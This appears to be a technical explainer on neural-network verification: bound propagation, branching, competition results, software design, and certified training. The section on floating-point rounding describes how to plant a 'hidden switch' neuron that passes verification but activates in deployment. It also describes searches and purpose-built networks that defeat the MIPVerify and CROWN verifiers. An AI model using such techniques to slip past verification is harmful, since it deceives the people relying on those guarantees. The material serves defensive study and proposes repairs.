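| Intervals | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1] | [−1/6, 1] | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds, area rule | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 3] |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 3] |

Better slopes don't help in the two-input example, because its upper bound uses only upper lines. In a deeper network they can help upper bounds too, because tighter ranges for early neurons move the upper lines of later ones. This is why α-CROWN optimises the bounds of hidden layers together with those of the output.

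### What the extra precision costs

In a network with L layers of n neurons each, an ordinary run takes about n²L multiplications, and an interval run takes about twice that. Propagating a zonotope with k noise symbols requires multiplying each weight matrix by a matrix with k columns, which is about as much work as k ordinary runs. At first, k equals the number of uncertain inputs, and it grows by one with every unstable ReLU.

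A verifier can save work by merging symbols. It replaces several columns of G with one private symbol per neuron, whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of that neuron's entries in those columns. The result is still sound, but it no longer records that the neurons shared the merged symbols. Albarghouthi describes limiting the number of symbols as trading precision for efficiency.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues calculate that backward substitution takes up to about n²L multiplications per neuron. A network has nL neurons, so bounding all of them takes up to about n³L² multiplications, or nL times as many as an ordinary run. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is 10,000 times as many. The neurons within a layer don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many of them at once. DeepPoly can also stop a substitution at an earlier layer and insert that layer's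 ranges, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

Linear bounds can also be computed forwards through the network. Two linear functions of the network's inputs then bound each neuron, and the amount of computation grows with the number of inputs instead of the number of neurons. This takes little computation for a controller with five inputs but a lot for an image with thousands of pixel values.

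Forward mode can also lose cancellations that backward mode keeps. Suppose a layer copies p = ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1], into two neurons, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. Backward substitution gives p − p = 0 before it replaces the ReLU with its linear bounds. In forward mode with lower slope 0, each copy has the bounds 0 and ½x + ½, so their difference gets the range [−1, 1]. Zonotope analysis also runs forwards, but it returns 0 because both copies share the noise symbol introduced for the ReLU.

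Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations of interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN keep all the weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. They adapt two methods for training large models across several GPUs so that the methods also work for verification.

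### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Splitting the input into pieces works with linear bounds, as it does with intervals. Singh, Gehr and colleagues split a range of rotation angles into smaller ranges and proved that a classifier's output stayed the same under any rotation of the image up to a given angle. In a ReLU network, a verifier can also split more directly, by treating the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately for an unstable neuron z. ReLU(z) is exactly z in the first case and 0 in the second, so neither case needs the two lines for this neuron.

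In the two-input example, splitting on the sign of a + b alone leaves the upper bound at 3. Splitting on both signs gives four cases, in which y is 2a, a + b, a − b or 0. None of these exceeds 2, so the upper bound is now exact.

The lower bound needs one more step. In the case where both signs are positive, y = 2a, which falls to −2 if the verifier considers the whole input square. It has to use the fact that a + b and a − b are not negative. For any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0,

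2a ≥ 2a − β₁(a + b) − β₂(a − b),

because the terms on the right subtract something that is at least 0. With β₁ = β₂ = 1 the right-hand side is 0, the true minimum. β-CROWN builds such multipliers into the backward substitution and optimises them like the slopes. As with the slopes, any allowed value gives a sound bound.

Once every neuron has a fixed sign, the network is a single affine function on a region with flat faces. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, then finds the function's exact minimum and maximum on that region. The analysis is therefore complete, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

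Splitting on m unstable neurons, those that can switch on or off within the input set, can produce up to 2^m cases, though branch and bound often keeps the number manageable. Because the count depends on these neurons and not on the number of pixels, splitting neurons often works better for images than splitting the input. PyRAT, a zonotope-based verifier, splits the input for small problems and the neurons for larger ReLU networks.

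The exponential worst case arises because ReLU networks can encode hard logic problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encode 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. With v variables and c conditions, the network has v inputs between 0 and 1 and c + 2v hidden neurons. One output reaches 1 for an input of zeros and ones that satisfies the formula, and another is positive if any input is not 0 or 1. An exact verifier for such networks can therefore solve 3-SAT, which makes ReLU verification NP-hard.

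Together with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, such an encoding also implied that exact verification takes time exponential in the size of the network. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026), so arguments that rely on it no longer hold. ReLU verification is still NP-complete, since that result never relied on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't provide a fast verification algorithm, because translating a network into 3-SAT can produce a formula far larger than the network.

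### What verifiers can solve

The yearly competition VNN-COMP runs verification tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often around 100 seconds. A tool solves the problem by proving the property or by giving an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in July 2026, when the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. These are the results of six of the 13 tools:

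| Tool | Approach | Solved | Share | Of these, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with splitting | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes and exact solvers | 3,108 | 92.1% | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic solver combined with bounds | 2,637 | 78.2% | 1,639 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,776 | 52.7% | 878 |
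| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 1,551 | 46.0% | 544 |

Vibecheck was new. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

SuperSimple runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It found most of the counterexamples that the winner found but only about a quarter as many proofs. The gap in proofs probably overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of using linear bounds rather than zonotopes, since the tools differ in many other ways and CORA skipped some benchmarks.

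The total is also weighted towards small networks. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. It solved 90.9% of the rest.

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tested its 186 properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved them all within a limit of about two minutes per property.

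The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. On residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 classes, it solved only 80% of the problems. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many neurons can switch within the input set and how close the property is to failing.

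On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to 1 and −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties. The best tool found counterexamples for 36 of them.

The way a network is written can affect how hard it is to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the function stays the same. A benchmark built with it contains both the original and the rewritten networks. The two best tools solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, while SuperSimple solved 52.

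### Transformers

Attention is harder to bound than ReLU layers because it multiplies computed values and applies softmax. A product st also has linear bounds. If s is at least l_s and t is at least l_t, then (s − l_s)(t − l_t) ≥ 0, so

st ≥ l_t·s + l_s·t − l_s·l_t.

This replaces the product with a plane that touches it only along two edges, and similar planes bound the product from above. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* uses linear bounds for the products of queries and keys, and describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

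Plain zonotopes have trouble with softmax as well. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, use zonotopes that also allow linear constraints and symbols restricted to two values. These zonotopes can describe sets with gaps and dents, but computing a range from them has so far required a solver that takes exponential time. The paper instead uses Lagrangian duality, the principle behind the β multipliers.

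VNN-COMP's transformer benchmark has two image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind. The task is to prove that changing every colour value by up to 1/255 leaves the classification of a small photograph unchanged. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the 200 properties and Vibecheck 55.5%. The designers had removed the easy cases, so the share among ordinary images would be higher.

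Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This may be correct, but the designers had also removed the images for which they found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" could get the same score. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Some larger networks with transformer parts are easier to analyse. One benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and some of these generators are built on vision transformers. The two best tools solved 20 of its 21 problems.

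The usual verification task for language is narrow. In the competition's sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifiers analyse only that small network.

Large language models are far beyond this scale. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as the larger of the competition's two transformer classifiers. Such a model also writes answers hundreds of words long, feeding each word back into its input, so a guarantee about the next word would cover only the first step.

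## How software swaps the arithmetic, and what rounding does to a guarantee

Engineers write a network for ordinary numbers, usually in Python. To analyse it, a verifier has to run the same computation with different rules for addition and ReLU. Rewriting every network by hand would be slow, and the new version might differ from the original, so verifiers swap the rules automatically.

### Compiling a function into building blocks

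In "Compiling to categories" (2017), Elliott adds a step to a Haskell compiler that translates a function into a combination of a few building blocks that contain no variables. Anyone can then run the same function on other kinds of values by defining another version of the blocks, without changing the compiler.

Two of the blocks combine functions. Composition, g ∘ f, runs f and then g. Pairing, f △ g, runs both functions on the same input and returns the two results as a pair. Mahler (2021), in *λ-Calculus, Combinatory Logic and Cartesian Closed Categories*, gives the rules that remove a variable x:

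- The function that returns x itself becomes id, the identity.
- A function that returns something without x in it, such as 3, becomes a constant function.
- A function that returns p(q) becomes apply ∘ (P △ Q), where P and Q are the translations of p and q, and "apply" runs the first member of a pair on the second.

After simplification, the example network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) becomes

add ∘ (ReLU △ (ReLU ∘ negate)).

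On x = 0.5, the pairing returns (0.5, 0) and the addition returns 0.5.

*The Simple Essence of Automatic Differentiation* (Elliott, 2018) computes derivatives by having each block return its value and a linear map that describes how a small change in the input affects the output. Composing two blocks passes the first block's value to the second and composes their linear maps, which is the chain rule. At x = 0.5, the route through the first ReLU has slope 1 and the route through the second has slope 0 · (−1) = 0, so the total is 1, the slope of |x| at that point.

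Other sets of blocks produce circuit diagrams or input for a logic solver, as in *Submitting Haskell functions to Z3* (2017). The documentation for Elliott's ConCat software, *Compiling to categories*, lists interval analysis among the applications that work.

The interval version must define a replacement for each type of value and each block. A number becomes an interval, a pair of numbers becomes a pair of intervals, and a constant c becomes [c, c]. Addition, negation and ReLU follow the endpoint rules. Pairing also needs a block that duplicates its input, turning a number x into (x, x). The dependency problem arises at this block, because the interval version turns [−1, 1] into ([−1, 1], [−1, 1]), which describes a whole square, although the pairs (x, x) all lie on its diagonal.

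A second, backward pass can recover some of the precision lost in the forward pass. Zucker's *a sketch of gimped interval propagation with lenses* gives each block a backward rule that narrows its inputs, and the rule for duplication intersects the two copies. Suppose y were between 1.5 and 2 in the example. Since p and q are at most 1, both would have to be at least 0.5. Then x would lie in [0.5, 1] according to one copy and in [−1, −0.5] according to the other. The intersection is empty, so y never reaches 1.5. The same argument rules out any value above 1, the true maximum that the forward pass missed.

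The ConCat documentation also warns that different compiler versions can produce different expressions with the same meaning. For intervals, this can change the width of the result.

### Overloading and tracing

Most programming languages offer a simpler route called operator overloading, which lets a programmer define what "+" means for a new type of value. Sinclair (1993) did this for intervals in Haskell in *Interval.hs*. Code written for numbers then accepts intervals without change.

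The method has trouble with branches. A programmer might write ReLU as "if x > 0, return x, otherwise return 0", but for x = [−1, 1] the test has no single answer. If the interval type defines ">" as "certainly greater", the test fails and the program returns 0, which is unsound because the true range is [0, 1]. A correct analysis has to follow both branches and combine the results. Zucker runs into a related limit in *compiling to categories 3 a bit cuter*, because Haskell's standard comparisons always return an ordinary true or false.

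Overloaded operators can also return a record of the operation instead of its result. Running the program once on such values, which programmers call tracing, yields the computation graph. An interpreter then goes through the graph and looks up each operation in a table of rules. This is the whole method for the example network, in Python:

```python
graph = [("b", "neg", ["a"]), ("p", "relu", ["a"]),
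         ("q", "relu", ["b"]), ("y", "add", ["p", "q"])]

def run(rules, a):
    values = {"a": a}
    for name, op, inputs in graph:
        values[name] = rules[op](*[values[i] for i in inputs])
    return values["y"]

numbers = {"neg":  lambda v: -v,
           "relu": lambda v: max(v, 0),
           "add":  lambda v, w: v + w}

intervals = {"neg":  lambda v: (-v[1], -v[0]),
             "relu": lambda v: (max(v[0], 0), max(v[1], 0)),
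             "add":  lambda v, w: (v[0] + w[0], v[1] + w[1])}
```

`run(numbers, 0.5)` returns 0.5, and `run(intervals, (-1, 1))` returns (0, 2), the same interval as in the earlier table. Both runs use the same graph and interpreter.

BoundLab, an early-stage library for zonotopes, works in this way. The user exports a network from PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and BoundLab matches each node in the exported graph to a registered rule. One of its examples applies ReLU to two neurons with centres 1 and −0.5 and radius 1. The first ranges over [0, 2] and the second over [−1.5, 0.5], so only the second is unstable, and the printed result contains one new noise symbol.

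BoundLab computes a range by going through the expression backwards and adding up the weights that reach each shared input. In the example on [−1, 1], x therefore cancels, as it did in the zonotope table.

auto_LiRPA does the same kind of work for linear bounds. Earlier algorithms such as CROWN covered plain layered networks, and auto_LiRPA extends them to general PyTorch graphs. The bounds are themselves differentiable, so a training program can adjust the weights to tighten them.

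Software can also use rule tables to compare two networks. BoundLab's *Differential Verification with diff.zono3* describes rules for a triple: a value in one network, the matching value in the other, and their difference. Ordinary zonotope rules give each ReLU its own noise symbol, so subtracting two identical copies of ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] gives a range of [−½, ½], even though the outputs are equal. If the triple records that the inputs differ by 0, a rule for ReLU can set the output difference to 0 as well.

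### Missing, loose and wrong rules

If the table has no rule for an operation, BoundLab normally stops with an error, as the short program above would. A missing rule therefore delays the analysis but does not produce a false guarantee.

The user can then write a rule for the operation or express it through other operations that already have rules. The second option is sound, but its bounds can be loose, for example when |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

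Some sound rules stay loose however small the input set is. For example, a rule that always returns [−1, 1] for sine is sound, because the sine of any number lies in that range. But on the input [0, 0.1], the true range is only about [0, 0.1]. Splitting the input into smaller pieces tightens many other loose analyses, but this rule still returns [−1, 1] for every piece. A useful rule has to become exact as its input shrinks to a point.

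A wrong rule is the most dangerous case because nothing signals the error. BoundLab's guide recommends sampling inputs, running the ordinary network on them, and confirming that every output lies within the bounds. This test can't prove that the rules are right, but a single output outside the bounds proves that one is wrong. Some rules are correct only under a condition. BoundLab's rule for 1/z assumes that z is positive, which holds in softmax because z is a sum of exponentials. Looking up the rule by the operation's name doesn't check whether z is positive in another network.

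### Outward rounding

A table of correct rules can still give wrong bounds, because the soundness proof assumes exact real numbers. Single precision, a common format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits, so rounding can change the result of each operation by up to one part in 2²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Double precision keeps 53.

The interval table above fails for this reason. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, but the exact sum of the two stored numbers is about 0.30000000000000002. If one input interval contains only the stored 0.1 and the other only the stored 0.2, the "add" rule returns an interval that excludes the exact sum.

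Outward rounding fixes this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The result becomes [0.29999999999999999, 0.30000000000000004], which contains the exact sum. For each operation, this widens the interval by at most about one unit in the last digit at each end, which is usually far less than the dependency problem adds.

The bigger drawbacks are slower computation and more engineering work. Processors can round up or down, but the fastest software for matrix multiplication often doesn't let users choose the direction. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* lists PyRAT among the few verifiers with directed rounding, but notes that PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, which can't control the rounding direction.

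A verifier can instead compute in the usual way and then add a bound on the total error. For a sum of n products in arithmetic with relative error u per operation, numerical analysis provides

|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

as long as no number becomes too small to store normally. In single precision with n = 1,000, the factor in front is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The bound holds for every order of addition, which matters because different machines add in different orders.

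### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

Outward rounding protects a verifier from its own rounding errors, but the deployed network also rounds, and it may round differently. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, all equal to 1, with weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The exact sum is 1. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so adding from left to right gives 0, while adding the two large terms first gives 1.

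An attacker could use this neuron as a hidden switch. If h is another value between 0 and M, the next layer can compute ReLU(h − Md), which is 0 when d is 1 and h when d is 0. The attacker can use h to carry any behaviour they like. A verifier that works in double precision with perfect outward rounding finds that d is exactly 1 and proves that the switch stays off, which is true in real arithmetic but not on the first machine. With single-precision u, the error bound above only places d between about −5 and 7, so a verifier that used it would not certify the network.

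Networks that nobody has tampered with have a milder version of the problem. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that they had trained in a standard way on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The verifier was MIPVerify, which is exact in theory but uses an optimiser that works in double precision. Their search had three steps:

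1. Dim an image until MIPVerify only just certifies it, so that an image darker by less than one part in ten million would fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of the altered image, keep those that bring a wrong answer closer, and continue until the running network misclassifies the image.

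They tried 32 images from each dataset on five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution, on processors and GPUs. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs, and at least once on every implementation. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, was the most vulnerable, with 32 successful attacks in 64 cases.

These figures show that an exact verifier's proof does not always hold for every input in the set. They are not failure rates for ordinary images, because the search targets places where the margin is almost zero.

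Looser verifiers are partly protected by accident. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds weren't tight enough to prove such a thin margin. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network to defeat it. The network has two class scores, u and 10⁻⁷, where u is the output of a ReLU that is barely off in exact arithmetic. CROWN merges the layers before this ReLU into a single matrix, which changes the rounding, and computes that u is always 0. In the running network, rounding errors push u above 10⁻⁷ and change the class. The attack worked on all five implementations. Multiplying the scores by 10⁷ and clipping them to the range from −2 to 2 makes them look normal.

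In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also built networks to exploit rounding errors, this time inside the verifier's optimiser, so that the robustness it computed differed from the network's actual robustness.

### Repairs

A margin for rounding error is sound only if it exceeds a proven bound on the error of the particular network and implementation. Jia and Rinard reject leaving a small margin, for example by proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because a network's designer can magnify rounding errors at will.

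Exact rational arithmetic would remove the verifier's errors, but Jia and Rinard doubt that it would be fast enough. The proofs would also apply only to networks that run in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of provided. They consider directed rounding more practical, if the analysis also covers the deployed software. Switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision number format could then invalidate the proof, so they recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

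Another repair changes the network so that rounding errors disappear. For example, if every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 then recovers the exact sum on any machine, provided the implementation's error is below 1/512. The network also has to round each activation to a multiple of 1/16 before the next layer, and the verifier needs a rule for this rounding, which is a staircase function.

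Jia and Rinard note that in the extreme case, where a network's weights are all 1 or −1, verification can be both sound and complete. Such networks can still be hard to verify in practice, as the competition's traffic-sign benchmark showed.

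## What intervals can prove in principle, and networks trained to suit them

Different networks can compute the same function, and interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds for some of them than for others. One can therefore look for a network on which plain interval arithmetic gives tight bounds, instead of looking for a better analysis.

### Cutting a function into slices

The two-ReLU network for |x| gets the range [0, 2] on [−1, 1] because intervals allow p and q to be large at the same time. Capping the sum at 1 would repair this case, but on [−0.5, 0.5] the capped network would still give [0, 1], which is twice as wide as the true range. It works better to cut the function into horizontal slices and cap each slice separately. With four slices of height ¼, slice i (for i = 0, 1, 2, 3) computes

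sᵢ = min(cᵢ(p) + cᵢ(q), 1),

where cᵢ(z) is 4z − i, limited to values from 0 to 1. The output is y = ¼(s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₃). Since p or q is always 0, this is still exactly |x| for every x between −1 and 1. The caps need only ReLUs, because min(s, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s), and the whole network has 22 of them.

| Input | Two ReLUs | Four slices | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
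| [−0.5, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| [−0.6, 0.6] | [0, 1.2] | [0, 0.7] | [0, 0.6] |

In the last row, the caps keep the two lowest slices at 1, and the top slice is 0. Only the third slice is loose, with an upper bound of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 0.4. The excess is therefore at most half a slice, or 1/(2k) with k slices.

### The interval approximation theorem

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* proves that something similar is possible for every continuous function. Let f be continuous on a closed and bounded set C of inputs, and choose any tolerance δ > 0. Then there is a network N such that, for every box B inside C,

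[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and N#(B) is the interval that interval arithmetic computes for N. The interval on the left is empty if l + δ is larger than u − δ. The same network N works for every box B. When B is a single point, the result reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, under which networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Baader, Mirman and Vechev first proved the interval version for ReLU in 2020, and the later paper extends it to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

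The construction also uses slices. It lays a fine grid over the inputs and builds a small subnetwork for each box with corners on the grid. The subnetwork's output is close to 1 inside the box and close to 0 beyond a narrow margin around it. For each slice, the network adds up the outputs of the subnetworks for all grid boxes on which f lies above the slice, then caps the sum at about 1 with a steep step function.

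The grid boxes have to come in all sizes. If B covers several small cells, every point of B lies in one of them, but interval arithmetic loses this fact because each cell's output ranges from 0 to 1 over B. A larger grid box that contains B has an output close to 1 throughout B.

This makes the network enormous. With 10 cells along each axis, there are 55 ways to choose a range on one axis, so two inputs give 3,025 grid boxes and ten give about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but nobody could build an image classifier this way.

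A much faster general method is unlikely, because the same paper shows that even estimating a network's range is hard. For networks whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, estimating the output range to within an error of δ is NP-hard for every δ below ½. If δ is above ½, the answer "exactly ½" is always close enough. The proof again encodes a 3-SAT formula as a network, but now the maximum output is above ½ + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most ½ − δ if it isn't, so estimating the range to within δ is enough to tell which is the case. The problem is also coNP-hard, by a similar encoding of formulas that are true under every assignment.

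Unless P = NP, no efficient program can convert every network into an equivalent one that suits intervals, even if it only has to handle networks that are already robust. If one could, a single interval run on the converted network would estimate the range and thereby solve an NP-hard problem.

### What no ReLU network can achieve

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict the approximation theorem. Its example has three points on a line, with 0 labelled +1 and both −2 and 2 labelled −1. Intervals of radius r around the points do not overlap when r is below 1, and the function 1 − |x| has the right sign throughout these intervals for every such r. But there is no single ReLU network for which interval arithmetic proves the right signs for every r below 1.

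The proof relies on a more general theorem. If a ReLU network takes the same value v at two points on a line, some interval strictly between the points has a computed range that includes v. Now suppose a network could be proved correct for every r below 1. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, some interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 has a computed range that includes 0. A radius slightly below 1 covers [a, b], so the proof of correctness fails for that radius.

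The sliced network shows the same effect. The function |x| equals 1 at −1 and 1, but with four slices the computed upper bound already reaches 1 on [−0.875, 0.875]. Adding slices moves the endpoints of this interval closer to −1 and 1, but no number of slices makes them equal.

The two theorems are compatible because the choices come in a different order. In the approximation theorem, we choose the tolerance first and then get a network for it. For radius 0.99, the function 1 − |x| stays at least 0.01 away from 0 on all three intervals, so any tolerance below 0.01 is small enough. Slices of height 0.01, continued up to |x| = 3 to cover the outer points, give proofs for every radius below 0.995. The limit theorem concerns a single network that must work for every radius below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the margin shrinks to 0, so no positive tolerance is small enough for all of them.

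Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as explaining why provably robust networks have low accuracy in practice. This seems too strong, because practical tasks fix the radius in advance, and the approximation theorem then applies whenever some continuous classifier is robust at that radius. The obstacles are the size of the network and the difficulty of finding it.

With one hidden layer, intervals fail even at a fixed radius. Mirman and colleagues place points at the even numbers, with labels that alternate between 1 and −1, and require the network to output exactly these labels at the points. For nine or more points, intervals cannot prove any such network correct at radius 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can robustly classify any finite set of points on a line, so the limit comes from the interval analysis. The theorems also don't cover activation functions that both fall and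 rise. Interval analysis gives the exact range of |x| for a network with a single absolute-value node, but in preliminary experiments such activations made networks no easier to train or verify.

Both theorems assume exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends the approximation result to networks that compute with rounded numbers.

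### Training on the worst scores the bounds allow

Training can produce a network that suits intervals without converting an existing one. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is large when the correct class scores low compared with the others. IBP training, introduced in 2018, runs the network on a box around each training image and computes the loss from the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on all the others, which are the worst scores the bounds allow.

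Suppose the correct class has a score in [2, 4] and two other classes have scores in [1, 3] and [−1, 0]. At the centres of these intervals, the usual cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + e^(2−3) + e^(−0.5−3)) ≈ 0.34.

With the worst scores, 2, 3 and 0, it is

log(1 + e^(3−2) + e^(0−2)) ≈ 1.35.

The second number is an upper bound on the loss for every image in the box. It depends on the weights through the centre-and-radius formulas, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other loss. Reducing it separates the scores and narrows the intervals.

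In an untrained network the intervals are so wide that the worst-case loss is a poor guide. Gowal and colleagues therefore started with a box of radius 0 and enlarged it gradually, over as many as hundreds of passes through the data. They minimised

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss)

and lowered κ as the box grew. Shi and colleagues later shortened this schedule by choosing initial weights that keep the interval widths steady from layer to layer. Some later work dropped the gradual change in κ, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that it was crucial for the best results.

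Gowal and colleagues reported verified error, the share of test images for which the verifier could not prove a correct classification throughout the box. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they reduced the best verified error from 19.32% to 8.05% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, they reduced it from 78.22% to 67.96% for changes of up to 8/255.

### Why loose bounds train well

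Training with intervals has often given better networks than training with linear bounds or zonotopes, even though these are usually tighter, and all the leading methods for ReLU networks use intervals.

Tightening the bounds somewhat helps when the box is small. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Kaulen and colleagues, it reached a certified accuracy (100% minus verified error) of 60.94% at 2/255, against 55.99% for plain IBP. At 8/255, plain IBP was slightly ahead, with 35.35% against 34.41%.

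One explanation concerns how the bounds respond to small changes in the weights. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) finds that CROWN's bounds are often discontinuous because its lower lines adapt to each neuron's range. The area rule for |x| shows how large a jump can be:

| Input | Lower bound, area rule | Interval result |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0.99] | −0.99 | [0, 1.99] |
| [−1, 1] | 0 | [0, 2] |
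| [−1, 1.01] | −1 | [0, 2.01] |

Gradient descent assumes that a small step changes the loss by a small, predictable amount, and this assumption fails at such a jump. Zonotope bounds are continuous, but the same paper finds them highly sensitive from early in training.

Another explanation is that interval training changes the network until the intervals are no longer loose. IBP training brings tightness close to 1, whereas Mao and colleagues found that methods without intervals barely raise it. High tightness severely restricts the network. When tightness is exactly 1, all paths from an input to an output must have the same sign, so in two linear layers with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, at most 19 of the 100 input-output signs can be chosen freely. With a ReLU between the layers, each output could only rise or only fall as an input grows, so the network could not compute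 |x|.

Mao and colleagues also found that wider networks improved certified accuracy, while deeper ones did not. Width loosens the intervals in an untrained network, but a trained network needs to be wide enough, because reducing many values to a few loses precision even with the best possible boxes.

Greater tightness does not always bring higher certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods under equal conditions. For small boxes, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to 0. For large boxes, there was no clear relationship between the two. Interval training thus makes proofs easier, but too much of it loses accuracy that a stronger verifier could have preserved.

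The usual ranking of the bounds can also reverse on networks trained with intervals. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested sequence models trained with IBP. On two Mamba-type models, plain intervals certified 46% and 51% of the cases, while CROWN-IBP certified 9% on each.

### Mixing intervals with attacks

Adversarial training uses a search to find a harmful image inside the box and trains on that image. The search may miss the worst image, so the resulting loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas IBP gives an upper bound. The successors of IBP aim between the two:

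- **SABR** runs intervals only on a small box around the harmful image.
- **TAPS** uses intervals for the first layers and a search for the rest.
- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the two losses.
- **AD-CERT**, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the adversarial loss in this average. On the harmful image, the network has to match the class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives for the original image.

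None of these losses is a guaranteed bound, but this doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. The weight on the interval loss can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

### Accuracy today

These are the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in the two 2026 comparisons. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The baseline is the ordinary accuracy Mao, Balauca and Vechev measured for the same type of network after standard training.

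| Images and radius | Baseline | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.25% | 98.53% | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.52% | 94.00% | IBP | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 79.21% | 65.08% | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues |
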